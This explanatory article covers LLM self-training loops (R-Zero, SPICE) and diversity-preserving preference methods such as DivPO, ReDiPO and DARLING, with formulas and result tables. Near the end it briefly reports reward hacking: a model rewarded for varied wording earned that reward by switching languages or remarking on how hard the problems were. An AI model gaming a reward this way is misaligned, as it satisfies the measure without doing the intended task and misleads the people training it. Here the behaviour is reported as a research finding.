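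R-Zero's target answers became less accurate as the problems got harder. VentureBeat reported that 79% were correct in the first round, and *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that this later fell to 63%. *SPICE* also reports that R-Zero's performance starts to decline after three or four rounds, although it declined after five when Liu, Jin and colleagues ran it.

The Challenger's reward probably contributes to this, because it favours problems on which the Solver's answers are split, where a majority vote is least reliable. As the target answers become less accurate, training rewards more wrong answers, and nothing outside the loop corrects them. The fall in accuracy doesn't mean that the Solver has become worse at mathematics, since it now faces harder problems.

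### SPICE: new documents in every round

SPICE, from Weston's group in October 2025, uses documents to supply that correction. Weston and Jack Lanchantin were its joint last authors. A single model plays two roles. As the Challenger, it reads a passage from the web and writes a question with an answer taken from the passage. As the Reasoner, it answers the question without seeing the passage.

The Reasoner makes eight attempts and gets a reward for each one that matches the passage's answer. The Challenger's reward depends on the variance of those results. If p is the share of correct attempts, the variance is p(1 − p), and the reward is:

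exp(−(variance − 0.25)² / 0.02)

If the Reasoner gets four of its eight attempts right, the variance is 0.25 and the Challenger's reward is 1. The reward falls to 0.82 if two are right, and to about 0.04 if all are right or all are wrong. The Challenger therefore learns to write questions that the Reasoner gets right about half the time, which also produce a useful training signal. Both roles then update the same weights, using a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation.

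Liu and colleagues trained each model for 640 steps on 20,000 documents, half about mathematics and half from the sources behind NaturalReasoning. The questions got harder during training. From a passage about the scale of the solar system, the Challenger at step 50 generated a question about the Moon's diameter, which the passage states. By step 480, it generated one about how far away an alien planet's star must be for the planet's moon to produce perfect eclipses. The step-200 Reasoner's success rate fell from 55% to 35% when it was tested on questions from later Challengers. On questions from the step-200 Challenger, the success rate rose from 55% to 85% with later Reasoners.

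The table gives average scores over 11 tests of mathematics and general reasoning. The "fixed writer" is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that also wrote questions from documents but did not learn during training. The OctoThinker models are Llama models with extra training in mathematics.

| Starting model | Before | R-Zero | Fixed writer | SPICE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8 | 39.5 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
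| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.0 | 46.3 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

The exact size of SPICE's lead is uncertain until someone reproduces the results. Of SPICE's 44 test scores, 20 match, to the decimal, the score of another method or the untrained model on the same test and starting model. Some ties are likely on a small test such as AMC, but a tie is much less likely on MMLU-Pro, which has thousands of questions. The matches look like a mistake in compiling the results.

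### How much the documents contribute

Removing the documents gives the most direct test of their value. In this experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 35.8 to 43.9 with the full method and to 40.7 without documents. The version without documents therefore achieved about 60% of the full improvement, and the model did not collapse during the run. Documents made the loop more effective, but this experiment is too short to show that they are necessary.

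The choice of documents mainly changed what the model got better at. Documents from NaturalReasoning's sources gave the best general reasoning average (37.0, against 29.8 with mathematics documents), and mathematics documents gave the best mathematics average (53.4 against 44.4). The mixture had no overall advantage, since it averaged 44.9 and the individual scores for mathematics documents alone average 45.0. Liu and colleagues report that second average as 43.2 and describe the mixture as best overall.

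Documents are still useful because they can contradict the answer a model already tends to give, which is all a majority vote can return. They also cover rare subjects that a model would seldom write about on its own, and the loss of rare content is the first stage of model collapse. The benefit may be smaller if the model was pretrained on much of the same text. The model can also misread a passage, and neither team reports how many of its document-based answers were correct.

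Later loops have used outside information differently or not at all. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), one model writes questions and another answers them using a search engine, without any human-written questions or answers. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (Deng, Wang and Wang, 2026) keeps the question writer fixed and uses the solver's results to select and modify the questions. Its solver performed about as well as R-Zero's in less than half the training time, so training the question writer may not be worthwhile, at least in a loop without documents.

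Documents protect against collapse only to the extent that people wrote them. Fan and colleagues warn that the web is now saturated with AI-generated text, so a loop that keeps collecting new pages could train on the output of earlier models. Older collections of web text contain less model output, but they lack anything people have written since.

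## Diverse Preference Optimization: rewarding good answers that are rare

New documents can make a model's questions more varied, but preference training can still make its responses to each question similar. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, tried to prevent this by changing the pairs of responses used in DPO. Their method, DivPO, favours good responses that the model rarely writes. They posted the paper in January 2025 and its fourth version in May.

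### Why preference training narrows a model

Preference training tries to raise a model's reward, R, without moving the model too far from a reference model, π_ref, which is normally the same model before training. If π is the model in training, the training maximizes:

expected R − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the trained model's responses, and β sets how heavily it counts against the reward. (The DivPO paper prints this term with the wrong sign, but its solution is correct.) At the optimum, each response has a probability proportional to:

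π_ref × exp(R/β)

If the reference model is equally likely to write either of two stories and one has a reward 0.2 higher, the trained model favours that story by 7.4 to 1 at β = 0.1 and by 55 to 1 at β = 0.05. The 0.2 gap may be only noise in the reward model, yet the other story almost disappears. A larger β would preserve more variety, but it would also keep the trained model closer to the reference model, which follows instructions less well.

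The standard objective preserves the relative odds that the reference model gives to two responses with equal rewards. If the reference model writes one name a hundred times as often as another equally good one, the trained model does too. DivPO aims to make all good responses about equally likely, so it has to correct such imbalances.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) argues that the KL term makes models overweight majority opinions. The term both encourages varied responses and penalizes those that are unlikely under the reference model. The paper proposes Soft Preference Learning, which weights these two effects separately, with α on variety and β on the penalty. The optimal policy is then proportional to π_ref^(β/α) × exp(R/α), so raising α reduces the effect of differences in both reference-model probability and reward.

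Distillation, or fine-tuning on another model's responses, can reduce output diversity more than DPO does. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, through its training and measured how much 16 responses to the same prompt differed in meaning. In the version trained to reason at length, supervised fine-tuning on two teacher models' responses removed 62% of the base model's diversity, and DPO removed another 4 percentage points. In the ordinary chat version, supervised fine-tuning removed 38% and DPO another 23 points. The finding matters for NaturalReasoning because much of its training was distillation.

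Some of that loss is harmless, because it consists of wrong answers that the model no longer gives. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38% of the drop remained on one set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following precise instructions.

### How DivPO chooses a pair

For each prompt, the model writes several responses and a reward model scores them. A threshold, ρ, defines two pools. At ρ = 0.3, the chosen pool holds every response in the top 30% of the range between the lowest and highest scores, and the rejected pool holds those in the bottom 30%. DivPO pairs the most diverse response in the chosen pool with the least diverse one in the rejected pool.

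Lanchantin and colleagues tried three measures of diversity:

- **Probability:** a response counts as more diverse if the model was less likely to write it. The score is the negative log probability, so higher means rarer.
- **Word frequency:** a response counts as more diverse if its words are less common among the other responses.
- **A judging model:** a large language model picks the most and least unusual responses.

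The example below uses probability, with ρ = 0.3.

| Response | Reward | Negative log probability | Pool |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| A | 1.0 | 5 | chosen |
| B | 0.9 | 12 | chosen |
| C | 0.75 | 20 | chosen |
| D | 0.5 | 30 | neither |
| E | 0.25 | 4 | rejected |
| F | 0.1 | 15 | rejected |
| G | 0 | 25 | rejected |

DPO pairs the best response, A, with the worst, G. But the model already writes A fairly often and hardly ever writes G, so training on this pair mostly reinforces what the model already does. DivPO pairs C, a good response that the model rarely writes, with E, a poor one that it writes often, so training makes C more likely relative to E.

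From there, training uses the ordinary DPO loss. With y_c as the chosen response and y_r as the rejected one, the loss is:

−log σ( β log[π(y_c)/π_ref(y_c)] − β log[π(y_r)/π_ref(y_r)] )

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Before training, π equals π_ref, so the part in brackets is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one.

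At ρ = 0, DivPO is the same as DPO. At ρ = 0.5, every response enters a pool. In the example, D then becomes the chosen response because it is the rarest, despite its middling reward.

### Personas and story keywords

The simplest experiment used a single prompt that asked for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation in a fixed data format. Every output in the right format earned the same reward, so DivPO selected among them only by diversity. The team added pairs of valid and invalid outputs so that the model would keep to the format.

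More than 10% of the characters generated by the original Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct were named Astrid. To measure diversity, the team generated 10,000 personas with each model and divided the number of different names, cities and occupations by the number of valid personas. The average across the three attributes was 24.07% for the original model, 20.44% after DPO and 45.73% after the better of two DivPO runs.

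The gap was wider in online training, where DPO fell to 8.54% and DivPO reached 54.14%. The paper's headline gain of "45.6%" is the difference in percentage points, and DivPO's figure is more than six times DPO's. Online DPO resembles a short self-training loop, since a model that writes fewer names also has fewer to learn from. In this case, changing the preference pairs was enough to reverse the narrowing.

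The task suited DivPO unusually well, though. For the best run, the team chose pairs by how often a name, city or occupation appeared, which is almost exactly what the test measures, and the team trained and tested on the same prompt.

In the second task, the model lists five words that could appear in a story with a given title. The team trained on 5,000 titles and tested on 1,000 others, and a reward model called ArmoRM scored quality. They counted the different words in 16 responses to each title, so the maximum is 80. The DivPO results below use probability as the measure of diversity.

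| Training | Different words | ArmoRM score | Wins against untrained model (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 47.8 | 0.1178 | – |
| DPO | 31.1 | 0.1759 | 83.5 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.1 | 34.3 | 0.1716 | 84.1 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.3 | 54.3 | 0.1645 | 67.7 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.5 | 72.1 | 0.1446 | 39.7 |

The headline gain of 74.6% compares DivPO's 54.3 words at ρ = 0.3 with DPO's 31.1. Lanchantin and colleagues put the loss of quality at 6.4%, based on the ArmoRM scores. The loss seems larger when measured by win rate, since DPO beat the untrained model 83.5% of the time and DivPO only 67.7%.

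At ρ = 0.5, DivPO lost most of its comparisons with the untrained model, even though its average score was higher. This is probably because the team gave a score of zero to any list without exactly five words. If the untrained model often broke that rule, its low average is a poor measure of its choice of words.

The choice of diversity measure also mattered. At ρ = 0.3, measuring diversity by word frequency gave 43.7 different words and measuring it with the judging model gave 42.3, both fewer than the untrained model produced. DivPO's gain was smaller in stories written from the keywords. The team had the untrained Llama model write a paragraph from each list, and at ρ = 0.3 the stories from DivPO's lists had 15% more different words than those from DPO's.

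### Ordinary requests

For general instruction following, the team trained on 10,000 WildChat prompts and tested on AlpacaEval 2. They counted the different words in 32 responses to each prompt.

| Training | Different words | Length-adjusted win rate (%) | Length relative to DPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1,393 | 23.56 | 1.38 |
| DPO | 995 | 41.30 | 1.00 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.1 | 1,181 | 42.68 | 1.03 |
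| DivPO, ρ = 0.2 | 1,178 | 44.07 | 0.96 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.3 | 1,327 | 41.70 | 1.04 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.4 | 1,455 | 42.29 | 1.12 |
| DivPO, ρ = 0.5 | 1,910 | 31.31 | 2.03 |

At ρ = 0.4, the paper reports a 46.2% increase in diversity over DPO, measured by the number of different words, and a 2.4% improvement in win rate. Those responses were also about 12% longer, but length can't explain most of the gain in diversity. At ρ = 0.3, responses were only 4% longer than DPO's and still had 33% more different words.

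The second figure is a rise of about one percentage point, from 41.30 to 42.29, which is smaller than the standard error of about 1.4 points. Even the best result, 44.07 at ρ = 0.2, isn't clearly better than DPO's. The experiment supports the claim that DivPO can add variety without losing quality, but doesn't show that it improves quality.

Quality drops sharply at ρ = 0.5, where DivPO can choose rare but mediocre responses. Increasing the sample from 16 to 64 responses per training prompt lowered its ArmoRM score from 0.1699 to 0.1244, while DPO's stayed close to 0.18. A larger sample probably contains stranger responses for DivPO to choose.

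### Different words or different ideas?

A model can express the same idea in many different words. Karouzos and colleagues found that the Olmo 3 models' responses became closer in meaning while variety of wording held steady or increased. On story prompts, the reasoning model's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

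Lanchantin later helped test such measures against human judgment. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) asked 11 people whether the two responses in each of 105 pairs were meaningfully different. Differences in vocabulary had a correlation of 0.63 with the majority's judgments. The correlation was 0.78 for embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, but only 0.28 for a measure based on how far the responses can be compressed. Lanchantin's team had used a compression measure to evaluate DivPO. Language models did best, at 0.90 or higher, when the researchers told them what kind of difference matters for each task. For a mathematics problem, this is the method of solution, and for a story, it is elements such as plot and setting.

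A model trained to preserve diversity may still write similar stories. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that story openings and emotional arcs both became more uniform under such training.

The best-known measurement of how similar models' responses are uses embeddings. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and sampled 50 responses to each request from each model. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82.

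These numbers are less alarming than they sound. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found almost the same average, 0.805, when 15 newer models wrote metaphors. But they found that two responses to the same prompt typically score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, because they share a topic and style. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8.

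In their own count of ideas, 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time still compared it to a river. People have also made this comparison since antiquity, and neither team has a usable sample of human responses to compare against. So current models clearly repeat themselves, but nobody has established how much more than people do.

### Later tests of DivPO

*Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* (Samuel, Chang and Iyyer, 2026) compares DivPO with its own method, ReDiPO, on NoveltyBench, which uses a trained classifier to group equivalent responses. The scores below are the average number of meaningfully different responses among ten.

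| Model | Before | DPO | DivPO | ReDiPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.56 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 6.00 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 5.57 | 5.17 | 5.23 | 7.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.16 | 3.67 | 4.97 | 7.42 |

DivPO changed diversity by 0%, −6% and −4% relative to the starting models, all within the margin of error, while ReDiPO raised it by 134%, 33% and 44%. DivPO did prevent most of the large loss of diversity that ordinary DPO caused on the Llama model. This is a more modest success than the original paper reports.

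The test may not show DivPO at its best. Samuel and colleagues built their own version, which split responses into high- and low-reward groups, and their description gives no value for ρ. They measured diversity by the average log probability of each token and kept the top-ranked pairs, which could favour odd phrasing over new ideas. They also trained only a small set of added weights, whereas ρ and the other settings in the original experiments were chosen for a different setup.

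ReDiPO takes some of its responses from the base model. The later, instruction-following model rewrites these in its own style without changing the idea. After filtering for safety and quality, the method pairs responses with similar rewards and prefers the one less like its nearest neighbour. This avoids a weakness in DivPO, which can only choose from what the current model writes. When Samuel and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to invent a monster for a game, all ten responses described translucent child spirits, so choosing among them could not produce a different kind of monster, such as a stone spider.

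How ReDiPO chose pairs still mattered. On OLMo-3-7B, it scored 5.76 when it paired responses at random, barely above the starting model's 5.57. Asking the starting models for unusual answers also helped less than ReDiPO, with scores of 3.75, 6.34 and 5.21. ReDiPO largely preserved the ability to follow instructions, but all the experiments used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

### DARLING: diversity as part of the reward

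Lanchantin and colleagues say that DivPO does not work with GRPO, which doesn't use preference pairs. Weston's group therefore added diversity to the reward in a method called DARLING (Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning), which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*.

DARLING first uses a classifier to group equivalent responses to a prompt. Each response's diversity is the share of the other responses that differ from it, and DARLING multiplies this by the quality reward. Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them use the same pun on "bug". Those two each differ from two of the other three jokes, so their diversity is 2/3. The remaining jokes differ from all three others, so theirs is 1. If all four have a quality reward of 0.9, the final rewards are 0.6, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9. GRPO would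 learn nothing from four equal rewards, but DARLING's rewards make the two jokes that don't share the pun more likely.

Li and colleagues also removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because it magnifies tiny differences between noisy scores. Removing it raised DARLING's NoveltyBench score from 3.35 to 5.49. The results below are for Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on 10,000 WildChat prompts as in the DivPO experiment.

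| Training | AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) | Different responses |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 31.9 | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7 | 2.08 |
| DivPO | 43.5 | 4.34 |
| DARLING | 55.2 | 5.49 |

DivPO's output was again less diverse than the untrained model's, this time in a test by its own group. DARLING was slightly more diverse than the untrained model and had the highest win rate. However, the diversity score favors DARLING because its reward uses a classifier trained on the same human labels as NoveltyBench's classifier. In Jain and colleagues' study, NoveltyBench's judgments had a correlation of only 0.60 with people's.

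The mathematics results measure correctness, so they don't depend on which answers that classifier labels as different. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 10,000 problems, using a separate classifier for solutions, and tested it on four sets of competition problems. The table gives the chance of a correct answer in one attempt and of at least one correct answer in 128 attempts.

| Training | One attempt (%) | 128 attempts (%) |
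|---|---:|---:|
| None | 14.32 | 50.17 |
| GRPO | 23.40 | 53.42 |
| GRPO with varied wording rewarded | 22.49 | 54.46 |
| DARLING | 26.91 | 61.04 |

With the 14-billion-parameter version, DARLING beat GRPO by 1.90 points when the model had one attempt at each problem and by 10.16 points when it had 128. Rewarding varied wording was much less useful. The model learned to earn that reward by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was.

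GRPO mainly made the 4-billion-parameter model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, while DARLING also increased the number of problems it could solve at all. That could help a self-training loop keep going, since the model would have more problems to learn from.
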